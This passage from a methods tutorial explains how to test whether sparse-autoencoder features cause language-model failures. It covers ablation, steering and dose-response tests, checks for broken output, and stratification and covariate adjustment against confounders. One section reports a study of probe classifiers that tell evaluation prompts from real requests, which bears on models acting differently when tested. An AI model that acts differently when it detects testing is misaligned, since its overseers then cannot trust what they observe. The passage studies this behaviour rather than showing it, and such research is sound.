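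Finally, the test may be too small to detect a real effect. In one of Antoun and colleagues' runs at layer 26, ablation lowered the rate of French by 6 points, but with 100 prompts the 95% interval ran from a rise of 6 points to a fall of 18. The company predicted a fall of at least 5 points. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 5-point fall reliably takes around 469 pairs, and the confirmation set has only about 400 legal requests. If the company finds no significant effect, it should report the interval and say whether it includes a 5-point fall.

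## Steering the feature

Ablation only takes away what a feature already contributes, so it can't show whether the feature would cause failures on prompts where it is silent. Steering can, because it adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations:

h′ = h + c·d_i

Here h is a token's activation vector at the chosen layer (x in the earlier formulas) and c is the steering strength. A positive c raises the feature and a negative c lowers it. Since d_i has length 1, the size of c is the distance that steering moves h.

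Steering applies the same change whatever the feature's current value. Suppose the legal-wording feature is 8 on one token and 0 on the next. Steering with c = −8 removes the feature's contribution from the first token, but it also pushes the second token 8 units in the opposite direction, even though the feature contributed nothing there. A variant called clamping avoids this by setting the feature to a fixed value with the edit formula from the first section.

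### How strong, and on which tokens?

A strength of 10 may be very large in one model and negligible in another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) set the range of c according to the average norm (length) of h at the steered layer. They used strengths up to 1,000 in Qwen3-1.7B, where the average norm was about 1,577; up to 400 in Gemma 2 2B, where it was about 772; and up to 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, where it was about 35.

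If d_i is orthogonal to h, steering multiplies the norm of h by √(1 + r²), where r = |c|/‖h‖. The cosine between the old and new vectors is then 1/√(1 + r²). The vector barely changes when r = 0.1, but when r = 1 it becomes 41% longer and the cosine falls to 0.71.

The average norm can be misleading, so the median norm is safer to use. In Qwen, c = −1000 gives r = 0.63 when calculated with the average norm, which should make the vectors 18% longer. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an increase of 57% and a cosine of 0.64, which corresponds to r = 1.2. A few tokens with very large activations probably inflated the average, so that most tokens received a push longer than their own activation vector.

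Steering strength should also be checked against the feature's natural range, because steering can have effects at values that ordinary text never produces. In Qwen, a philosophy-of-mind feature's mean activation was only about 12 higher on answers with philosophical vocabulary than on recipes and car instructions, a difference far smaller than a steering strength of 500.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to steer only the prompt tokens or the generated ones too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered every token, which gives larger effects. But steering the generated tokens can make the model write words associated with the direction regardless of how it understood the prompt. The written plan for the legal-wording feature covers only the customer's request, so the main test should steer only the request's tokens. If failures appear only when the company also steers the answer, the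 direction can make an answer fail, but this is little evidence about how the model reads legal requests.

### Raising and lowering

Steering tests sufficiency by raising the feature on prompts that the model passes. It tests necessity, as ablation does, by lowering the feature on prompts that the model fails, but a large negative c does more than remove the feature.

The first test, whether steering increases failures, is easier to pass for the wrong reason. A strong enough push in almost any direction will damage the model and cause failures. Damage rarely corrects wrong answers, so a decrease in failures is harder to produce by accident, unless the model was doing worse than guessing.

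Choosing prompts by their past results creates another problem if the model samples its answers. A prompt that fails 40% of the time will sometimes pass and be counted as a "passing" prompt, and it can then fail on the next run without any steering. The comparison should use fresh unsteered answers to the same prompts. A simpler approach is to raise the feature on all prompts where it is inactive and lower it on all prompts where it is active.

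### A dose-response test

A single strength can miss an effect or produce a spurious one, so it makes sense to try several. The company would first measure how active the feature is on natural legal requests. It would then run the same prompts at strengths from a fraction of that value to several times it, in both directions. At each strength it would record the failure rate, the share of incoherent answers and the performance on other tasks. It would repeat this with, say, twenty random directions of the same length, applied to the same tokens.

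Suppose the feature is typically 8 on legal requests and the median norm is 100. On plain requests, the results might look like this:

| Strength c | Failures, legal-wording feature | Failures, random directions | Incoherent answers, legal-wording feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| 4 | 12% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 16% | 9% | 0% |
| 20 | 22% | 11% | 3% |
| 60 | 71% | 48% | 64% |

The rows for strengths 4 and 8 are the best evidence, because both strengths are within the feature's natural range, the failure rate rises with strength, and random directions have no effect. The row for 20 shows the direction's effect at values the feature rarely takes. The last row shows the largest effect but is nearly useless as evidence, since most of the answers are broken.

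Incoherent answers should stay in the analysis as a separate category. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) excluded them when measuring how steering changes refusals, which removed about 24% of the rows at one layer. In a failure test, excluding them would leave a different set of prompts at each steering strength, and those left at high strengths would probably be the more robust ones.

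If the company wants to report a single steering strength, it should choose that strength on separate prompts and then test it once on the confirmation set.

### A self-disclaimer feature that reduced disclaimers

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that testing only one steering strength can hide some of a feature's effects. They labeled one Qwen feature "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most tended to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and generated 12 answers per question at each strength.

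| Strength c | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by repetition detector | Word diversity relative to c = 0 | Answers with intact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Word diversity is the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words. An answer counts as intact if its word diversity is at least 0.60 and no five-word sequence occurs twice.

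Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was steered up or down. From +1000 alone, one would have concluded that the feature suppresses them. At +500 the model often wrote in a contemplative style instead, with sentences like "I ponder on the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only one part of the feature's range. But only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact. Steering left the text mostly intact only at −500, where disclaimers fell somewhat, as the label would predict.

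A Gemma feature with a similar label gives a cleaner result. On three introspective prompts, with 36 answers at each strength, lowering the feature by 200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Word diversity was 0.98 of the unsteered level, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this as one voice replacing the other, but every answer used "we", so the 61.1% with a disclaimer must have had both. Even so, the direction has a clear effect that isn't in its label, like OpenAI's "provocative" feature. Disclaimers fell to 2.8% at −400 and 55.6% at +400, but the text at both strengths was highly repetitive.

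It is unclear how common such features are. An automatic search through the top 50 Qwen features flagged one more, but steering it produced broken text. In Qwen, the steering strengths that change the model's style also tend to break its sentences, so the search was very unlikely to find a feature that changed the style without also breaking the text.

### Broken text that the detectors miss

The repetition detector in these experiments flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row. Many steering studies rely on rules like these, which miss text that keeps repeating the same phrases. That is why the detector flagged nothing at +500 in the table.

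Another common check measures surprise, or how unlikely the steered answer is under the unsteered model. A limit on surprise can let through broken answers and exclude interesting ones, because repetition is easier to predict than a new style. The one extra feature that the search flagged had produced lists such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", and their average surprise was only 1.3 times the baseline, compared with 6.8 times for the contemplative answers. Khan and colleagues' filter combines a rule for repeated words, a minimum length and a limit on surprise, so it may have missed recycled phrases too.

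Measuring word diversity catches much of this, but not all. In one set of runs, the repetition detector flagged 54.2% of answers although their average diversity was 1.17 times the baseline. Longer texts also repeat more words, so diversity is only comparable between answers of similar length. The company should use both checks and have someone read a random sample at each steering strength without knowing which answers were steered.

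### Several features at once

Steering several features at once is useful if any one of them can produce the failure by itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added together the directions of three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder. Lowering any one by 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but lowering all three produced templates filled with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

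This comparison changes the length of the steering vector as well as the number of features. The three directions are nearly at right angles, so their sum has a length of 1.91, and a joint strength of −500 moves the activations about as far as −1000 does with one feature. At roughly equal length, 7 of 72 answers (9.7%) contained the invented codes with joint steering, compared with 1 of 90 with the philosophy feature alone. The confidence intervals touch, so there is some evidence of a joint effect in Qwen. In Llama, 20.8% of answers to unrelated prompts were degenerate with joint lowering and 12.5% with a single feature lowered at matched length, which is not a clear difference.

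The random directions were meant to test whether the length of the push alone explains the damage. With 50 random directions of matched length in Qwen, only 6 of 2,400 answers contained the codes. But the detector for these codes includes patterns taken from the joint steering outputs, such as "Vc. 100+", so it is biased towards finding codes in those outputs. On the ordinary repetition detector, the random directions did more damage than joint steering (8.5% against 4.2%), though they left word diversity somewhat higher (0.65 of the baseline against 0.56). In Llama, the random directions did much less harm than lowering the features, with no degenerate answers out of 120.

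A random direction is also a weak control for a feature, because it is unlikely to align with anything the model uses. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried five other sets of three features, all active on ordinary prompts and matched for length. None of the 360 answers produced with these sets contained the codes, but between 8.3% and 54.2% were degenerate, compared with 4.2% for the original three features. A failure test needs both controls. If the legal-wording feature raises failures more than random directions but no more than other active features, pushing the model along almost any direction it uses has the same effect.

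### Detecting a failure and repairing it

A feature that detects failures well may still not help repair them. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, report results that are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature detected wrong programs with an F1 score of 0.821, while steering a different feature fixed only 4.04% of wrong programs and broke 14.66% of correct ones. The detection result is also much weaker than its F1 score suggests.

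The model wrote solutions to short Python problems, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all three tests. Only 29.9% did. Labeling every program wrong would therefore give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.82. The feature had the same F1 score, with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, so it flagged about 98% of all programs. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of wrong programs, was about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

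The steering percentages have different denominators. They match 11 of 272 wrong programs fixed and 17 of 116 correct ones broken, so the number of correct programs fell from 116 to 110. With only 28 results changed, a split of 11 to 17 is compatible with steering having no net effect. Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength, 29, to fix as many programs as possible, without counting the ones it broke. They suggest steering only when the detecting feature predicts an error, but the feature nearly always predicts one at the reported threshold, so this would make almost no difference.

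The researchers chose the detecting feature, in layer 19, because it had the largest t-statistic comparing average activation on wrong and correct programs when the feature fires. They chose the steered feature, in layer 16, because the share of programs it fired on was 22 percentage points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones. They never steered with the detecting feature, so lowering it might still fix errors. A third feature, in layer 25, fired more often on wrong programs. Removing its direction from the model's weights fixed 2.2% of errors, while removing the direction of an unrelated control feature fixed 5.5%. Steering with the layer 25 feature at a strength of 287 made the model repeat the digit 8, and steering with the control feature at that strength also produced broken text.

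Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether features that detect a failure can be used to repair it, in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a medical hazard. The model caught 65 hazards and missed 79, even though a simple classifier on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with a score of 0.982. An SAE had 3,695 features associated with hazards. The researchers clamped the top 20 to their average values on the hazards the model had caught. This fixed none of the misses and broke none of the correct detections. Doubling the values also had no effect.

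Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. Their experiment can't rule out that the change was too weak, since clamping random features also had no effect. Testing a wider range of strengths would have helped distinguish these explanations. The SAE was also poor. It was trained on only these 400 messages, and about 1,455 features were active on an average token. A better program for reading the model's answers raised the measured share of hazards caught from 45% to 73%, so many of the "misses" were probably grading errors.

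The same study also steered with a direction that was not an SAE feature, the difference between the average activations on caught and missed hazards. At strength 1, this direction fixed 5 misses and broke 5 correct detections, while a random direction fixed 7 and broke 7. At strength 5, it gained 10 detections overall, while the random direction lost 6. Its effect could be distinguished from random damage only at the higher strength, which shows the value of testing several strengths against a control.

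Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of three features that had looked like reasoning features. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model that scored 13.6% had probably stopped giving usable answers, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether that feature has anything to do with reasoning.

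### Predicting side effects

A full dose-response test for every candidate takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand which features can be steered with few side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction to the last token of various texts, mainly at a strength of 1. Duan measured each feature's *stability* and *collateral*. Stability is how closely the change in the model's output on each text matches the average change, measured by cosine similarity. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

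Duan then tried to predict the number of changed features from properties that can be computed without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, how often it fires together with other features, and how strongly its direction affects the output words. For unseen features, the predictions correlated with the measured number at 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.56 and 0.63 in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B.

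The benefit of choosing features by these predictions depended on the model. In GPT-2, the features with the best predictions were more stable than those with the worst (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral. In Pythia only stability improved, in Llama only collateral improved, and in Gemma collateral improved slightly. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule from one model may not work in another. Even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, so a feature that raises failures on one kind of request may do something quite different on another.

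Khan and colleagues measured the smallest steering strength at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but only −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model. They attribute this pattern to overlap between feature directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also adds 4 units along the other, and the effects of several neighbours that promote refusal can add up.

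This matters for a causal test because, when steering a feature at low strength changes the failure rate, much of the effect may come from its neighbours. In Duan's GPT-2 experiments, features with close neighbours also disturbed more features downstream. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features steers better than using them separately. Combining features is useful for controlling a model, but it makes it harder to tell which one caused the effect.

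### Do SAE features steer well?

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
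|---|---|
| Steering with an SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Steering with the difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| LoRA (training a small addition to the weights) | 0.615 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |

Methods that detected a concept better did not necessarily steer better, and stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the features' labels, which another language model had written.

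Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs had not had a fair test. They matched features with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature received the tag "baseball" if it fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches from each site among features whose directions affect the output. In Gemma 2 9B, the selected features from several sites scored close to LoRA but below prompting.

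Better labels explain only part of this. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so choosing different features also helped. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is an easier concept to write about than many of the original descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature. They describe the original study as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues had chosen it for each concept. The new method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

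Most of this dispute doesn't matter for testing whether a feature causes failures. AxBench tests whether a feature adds the concept in its label, so a feature with the wrong label scores badly however strongly it affects the model. Whether the feature causes failures doesn't depend on its label. The better results from prompting don't matter either, because the company is looking for a cause, not the best way to control the model. Removing the filter for effects on the output lowered the scores only modestly, which suggests that careful matching by correlation can find features that affect what a model writes. But adding a topic to a text is probably much easier than causing or repairing a mistake.

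Good steering scores don't show how the model normally works. When a feature tagged "alcohol" was raised, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. This shows that raising the feature can introduce the topic, but not that the model relies on the feature when it discusses alcohol without steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage". If raising the legal-wording feature makes plain requests fail, the company still needs the ablation result before it can say that the feature causes failures on real legal requests.

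## Ruling out words and features that occur together

A harmless feature can come to fire on most of a model's failures in several ways, and each calls for a different test:

| Source of the association | In the legal-wording example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A shared word | The feature fires on "shall" in any style of writing | Add or remove that word alone |
| A second property of the prompts | Legal requests are longer | Compare prompts of equal length, then vary wording and length separately |
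| Task difficulty | Customers who write in legal language ask harder questions | Reword the same question |
| A common source | Most legal requests come from one dataset, which the model does badly on | Compare prompts within each dataset |
| Several features with one signal | Another feature fires on the same prompts, and the model uses that one | Ablate each feature alone, then both together |

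Words, length, difficulty and source are properties of the prompts, so rewriting or regrouping the prompts can separate them from the labelled property. Separating two features that always fire on the same text requires changing the activations, because any edit to the text that changes one feature will also change the other.

Difficulty is the hardest of these to measure. If the company rates a request by how often its own model fails on it, it will be comparing requests with equal failure rates, and nothing will seem to affect failure. Another model's failure rate is a better measure, but legal wording may make that model fail more often too. Giving the other model only the plainly worded versions of the requests avoids this problem.

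### Comparing prompts of equal length

In the invented example, length accounts for the whole gap. Of the 400 prompts where the legal-wording feature fires, 300 are long. Of the other 600, only 100 are. Long prompts fail 30% of the time and short ones 5%, whatever their wording:

| | Long prompts | Failures | Short prompts | Failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 95 (23.75%) |
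| Feature silent | 100 | 30 (30%) | 500 | 25 (5%) | 55 (9.2%) |

This reproduces the 95 and 55 failures exactly. Dividing the prompts by length and comparing within each group is called stratification, and each group is a stratum. To get one number for all the prompts, weight the difference in each stratum s by the stratum's share of the prompts:

Σ_s P(s) [P(F | feature fires, s) − P(F | feature silent, s)]

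The weighted average of the differences within the length strata is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0 points, compared with 14.6 points before stratification. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +5 points, so a small association at equal length remains possible.

The strata have to be narrow. If "long" covers everything from 200 tokens to 2,000, the legal requests may still be longer than the others in that stratum. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) matched two sets of prompts, with median lengths of 248 and 113 characters, by sorting them into 30 length bins and drawing equal numbers from each set in every bin. But each added property multiplies the number of strata. Five yes-or-no properties produce 32, leaving an average of about 31 of the company's 1,000 prompts in each. Stratification also accounts only for properties that someone has thought to record.

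### Crossing wording with length

Prompt length could also explain a positive result from the prompt edits. In the invented test with 155 legal requests, plain wording lowered the failure rate from 29.7% to 20.0%. Suppose all 155 requests were long, and plain rewriting made 40% of them short. If long prompts fail 30% of the time and short ones 5%, the failure rate would fall to 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, even if the wording itself had no effect. The paraphrase baseline doesn't control for this, because it matches the number of tokens changed, not the final prompt length.

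A four-cell design can separate the two. The experimenter writes each request in four versions: long and legal, long and plain, short and legal, short and plain. All four ask the same question and have the same correct answer. The possible explanations then predict different failure rates:

| Explanation | Long, legal | Long, plain | Short, legal | Short, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length matters | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
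| Only wording matters | 24% | 9% | 24% | 9% |
| Wording matters only in long prompts | 30% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

The effect of wording is the legal-minus-plain difference, averaged over the two lengths. The interaction is how much that difference changes between the two lengths, which is 15 points in the last row. Estimating an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes about four times as many requests, so a design with enough requests to measure the effect of wording may have far too few to measure the interaction.

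The experimenter has to decide what "long" means when writing the versions. Adding irrelevant background makes a prompt longer without making the question harder. If the padded prompts don't fail more often, length in the original data was probably a proxy for something else, such as the number of conditions in a contract, and the experimenter should cross that factor with wording instead. Recording the feature's activation in all four cells also helps, because a feature that is active in both long cells and silent in both short ones responds to length, whatever its label.

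Devbunova used such a design to study whether language models recognise that someone is testing them. Earlier studies had trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to tell test questions from ordinary user requests. But the test questions came from benchmarks with a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and the user requests were free-form. So Devbunova added the two missing cells: conversational prompts from a dialogue test, and user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. These are the shares of prompts classified as tests, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

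| Classifier trained on | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, free-form | User requests, free-form | User requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual two cells | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first classifier had learned the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without that format had almost no effect on it.

The second row is weaker evidence that the model represents being tested. The free-form tests all came from one dialogue dataset, and the user requests in benchmark format all went through the same rewriting model. A classifier could score well by recognising each source, and Devbunova could not rule this out because she tested it on further prompts from the same four sets. She also matched length only between the original two cells. A stricter test would train the classifier on some sources and evaluate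 it on others.

The rewriting model also filled in answers in some of the requests. Before Devbunova removed these, the first classifier marked only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests, compared with 94% to 95% afterwards. The filled-in answers had therefore hidden part of the effect of format.

### When two properties never separate

Stratification only works if every stratum contains prompts with the feature active and prompts with it inactive, a condition known as overlap or positivity. If all 400 legal requests were long and all 600 others were short, no legal request could be compared with a plain one of similar length. The 14.6 points could be due to wording, length or both, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If two of the legal requests were short, a regression would produce an estimate, but it would depend heavily on those two.

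The training data for Marks and colleagues' classifier of professions had this problem. Gender and profession were perfectly correlated, so no one could tell from the labels which of the two the classifier should use. The researchers got that information by reading what each feature responded to. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment with three language models, using a sparse linear classifier to find the features, and reports comparable accuracy with fewer features.

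Regression adjustment makes a lack of overlap easy to miss. One version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, adjusts each model's score for the length of its answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this requires some long and some short answers from every model, and that the benchmark doesn't check for them. If a model writes only long answers, its adjusted score is an extrapolation.

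Adjusting for the entire text would cover every confounder in it but, like adjusting for a full embedding, would leave no comparable texts with and without the property. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, deal with this by training a summary of the text that keeps the information relevant to confounding and drops whatever predicts only the property. This works if the lack of overlap is only apparent. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this from a true lack of overlap, where the confounders leave no variation in the property and the data can't identify the effect. For example, if nobody sends long requests in plain wording, the company has to write some.

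### The "keys" prompts in GPT-2

GPT-2's failures on prompts with "the keys" involve both a shared word and several features that carry the same signal. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 name-completion prompts with a program that picked two of 29 first names, one of eight objects, one of eight places and one of four sentence forms for each. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the 255 with other objects.

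Because the program assigned the objects at random, names, places and sentence forms differ between the two groups only by chance. The gap of 86 points is therefore a good estimate of how much the failure rate rises when "the keys" replaces another object. If the object made no difference, the chance of so uneven a split would be about 10⁻³². Neither the plural nor the word "the" is enough to explain the failures. "The flowers" is also plural, and four other objects also come with "the", but none of the seven other objects had a failure rate above 16.2%.

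It is less clear why "the keys" causes failures. The scoring counts anything except the right name as a failure, including a continuation like "gave the keys to the car". If GPT-2 wrote that, it was completing a common phrase and may not have confused the two people. Comparing the probabilities it gives the two names on these prompts would help settle whether it did.

The feature was not randomised in this way. Feature 17,491, which had a Cohen's d of 2.93 and a label about cryptographic keys, was active on 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, the same counts as for the word. It was essentially inactive on prompts with other objects. Stratifying by object therefore doesn't help, because whether the feature is active doesn't vary within either stratum. Its activation strength doesn't help either. The reported averages imply a mean activation, where it fired, of about 14.9 on failed prompts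 and 14.5 on successful ones, although the comparison is rough with only three successes.

The feature also predicts failure only about as well as the word "keys" does. The feature alone scores 0.839 at separating failures from successes, and a rule that predicts failure whenever the object is "the keys" would score 0.838. The raw activations score higher, probably because they also contain information about the other 19 failures.

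Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then subtracted the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. The number of correct answers fell from 3 to 2. The other 255 prompts were unaffected, as expected, because the feature is inactive on them. With only 2 correct answers afterward, the ablation fixed at most 2 of the 42 failures. At least 40 still occurred without the feature, which is strong evidence that the feature, taken alone at this layer, is not necessary for them.

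The paper describes the result as showing that the feature is not a "sufficient cause", but ablation can't show that. Testing sufficiency would mean taking prompts about books or drinks that GPT-2 gets right, adding the feature at the values it has on "keys" prompts, and counting how many then fail. The feature could pass this test despite the ablation result if another feature is also enough to cause the failure.

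Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave three explanations open. The feature may only detect the word, other features may also contribute to the failure, or the computation that causes the failure may happen before layer 8, where they made the edit. Their results suggest that other features at least carry the same information. The top ten features together predicted failure no better than the first alone (0.837 against 0.839). When the researchers generated new prompts with four other random seeds, the top feature was 7,536 (twice), 10,960 and 19,149, all in the top five the first time. If ten features all detect "keys", small differences between prompt samples would determine which one ranks first.

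The natural next test is to ablate the ten features together, with ten equally active features as a control, and to repeat this at an earlier layer. Without the 45 prompts, only 5 features were significantly associated with failure, compared with 146 before, and the largest Cohen's d was 1.40. Most of the original 146 associations probably reflected one word, although part of the drop is because the remaining 255 prompts include only 19 failures, too few to detect weak associations.

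### Why regression cannot choose between such features

Regression alone can't solve this problem. Guo and colleagues give an example of two numbers that are always equal. Regressing the output on the first number gives a slope of 1, although changing that number has no effect. The slope reflects the second number's effect, because the two numbers always change together in natural prompts, whereas an edit changes only one. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

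Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take the change in output that a regression predicts for some edit, and subtract the edit's actual effect as estimated from gradients. The difference is exactly

R + O − C

R is the error from using the slope across prompts in place of the model's average sensitivity on each prompt, and it is zero if the output depends linearly on the activations. O is the omitted-variable term, which arises because the activations that vary with the feature across prompts are not those the edit changes. C measures whether the edit tends to be larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. C is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but it can be nonzero for ablation.

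They measured these terms in four language models after stratifying the prompts by task, correct answer and length. Without stratification, the regression slopes would mostly have reflected differences in answer and length. Even within strata, the median effect of steering was only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the slope implied, and R and O were each typically about half the size of the slope or larger. These strata had at most eleven prompts each, so any single slope is noisy, but the pattern held in all four models. So matching prompts on task, answer and length is far from enough to establish that the model uses a feature.

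### Selecting features with covariates

Adjustment is still useful earlier on, when choosing which features to test. The simplest approach is to put the known confounders, or covariates, into the regression that ranks the features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this to find out which features of an answer people prefer. Adapted to failures, their model is

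P(F) = σ(a + β_i f_i + γ · x)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and x holds the covariates. Features are then ranked by the size of β_i. In the legal-wording example, β_i is 1.13 without covariates and 0 once x records whether the prompt is long.

Movva and colleagues used the difference in length between two answers as their only covariate. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower at equal length, and using headings, lists and bold type with one 19 points higher. They add that these features need not cause the preferences. Their SAEs are small and trained on text embeddings, so the features describe the answers, not the internal activity of the model that wrote them.

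A single coefficient per feature misses cases where the association differs between strata. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, offer two methods for this, both based on the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The first, *interaction-lasso*, gives each feature an additional coefficient for its product with each covariate C:

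score = Σ_i β_i f_i + δC + Σ_i γ_i f_i C

This can detect a feature that is associated with failure in long prompts and with success in short ones, even if the two associations cancel overall. The second method subtracts the stratum's average from each feature and from the outcome, so only differences within strata remain, and then gives small strata more weight. It assumes that an association has the same direction in every stratum.

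Xu and colleagues tested both on summaries of bills from the US Congress, which they sorted into two groups so that they knew the true differences. In one test the relevant topics were rare in one of the groups, and in the other the differences reversed between two time periods. The scores show how well the descriptions of the selected features matched the true differences, with 1 as a perfect match:

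| Method | Relevant topics rare | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.230 | 0.362 |
| Interaction-lasso | 0.211 | 0.576 |
| Averages subtracted, small strata weighted up | 0.534 | 0.335 |
| Language model shown examples of the true differences | 0.684 | 0.788 |

Each method helped only in the situation it was designed for, so a researcher needs some idea beforehand of whether associations reverse. The first column is also a weaker test of confounding than it looks. Six topics differed between the groups, but only the three that the covariates pointed to counted as correct, so the ordinary lasso was penalized for finding real differences in the other three. The result does show that covariates can direct the search to chosen strata, which is useful.

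In a further test on congressional speeches and classroom transcripts, experts rated the descriptions that only the adjusted method found at 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary lasso found. This result is encouraging but rests on four experts and five descriptions from each method. Xu and colleagues say that their methods can't correct for covariates that nobody specified and don't make the results causal.

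Another option is to treat the other features as covariates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations with one another but no link of their own to the outcome. The method selects a feature only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy. This limits the share of false discoveries, but it requires more prompts than features, so the researcher has to shorten the dictionary first. It would also work poorly on the ten "keys" features, because each adds little once the other nine are known. The paper notes that the selected features need not be causally important.

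### Adjusting for a consequence

All of this assumes that the property does not affect the covariates, which may not hold for prompt length. Customers who use legal wording may have more to ask, in which case length is a confounder and adjusting for it is right. But legal wording may also make requests longer. Suppose the 400 legal requests, if written in plain language, would be long as often as the other 600, or one time in six. Their failure rate would then be 30%/6 + 5% × 5/6, or 9.2%, and legal wording would cause the entire 14.6-point gap by making requests longer.

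The table of failures is the same in both cases. The right analysis depends on where the length comes from and what the company wants to know. If the company is deciding whether to ask customers to write plainly, it needs the total effect, including any effect through length, so it should not fix the length of the plain versions. The four-cell design gives the effect at a fixed length, which the company needs to find out whether the model misreads legal terms.

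The length of the model's answer is riskier to adjust for, because the answer always comes after the prompt. Suppose half of the legal requests and half of the plain ones are hard. The model fails on 40% of hard requests and 10% of the rest, regardless of wording. It writes long answers to all legal requests, but only to the hard plain ones. Among requests with long answers, the model then fails on 40% of the plain ones and 25% of the legal ones. Someone who adjusts for answer length would conclude that legal wording prevents failures. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) discusses variables that distort estimates in this way, which econometricians call "bad controls".

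*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines a stage of training that made a model's answers about ten times shorter and also changed how often a detector found disclosures in them. When the researchers added answer length to their regression, the estimated effect of the training changed sign. They discarded this result, asked the models for answers of specific lengths, and compared the answers by requested length. Most of the gap in disclosures appeared when they varied the requested length alone. They conclude that length is sufficient to produce most of the gap, but not that the training worked through length.

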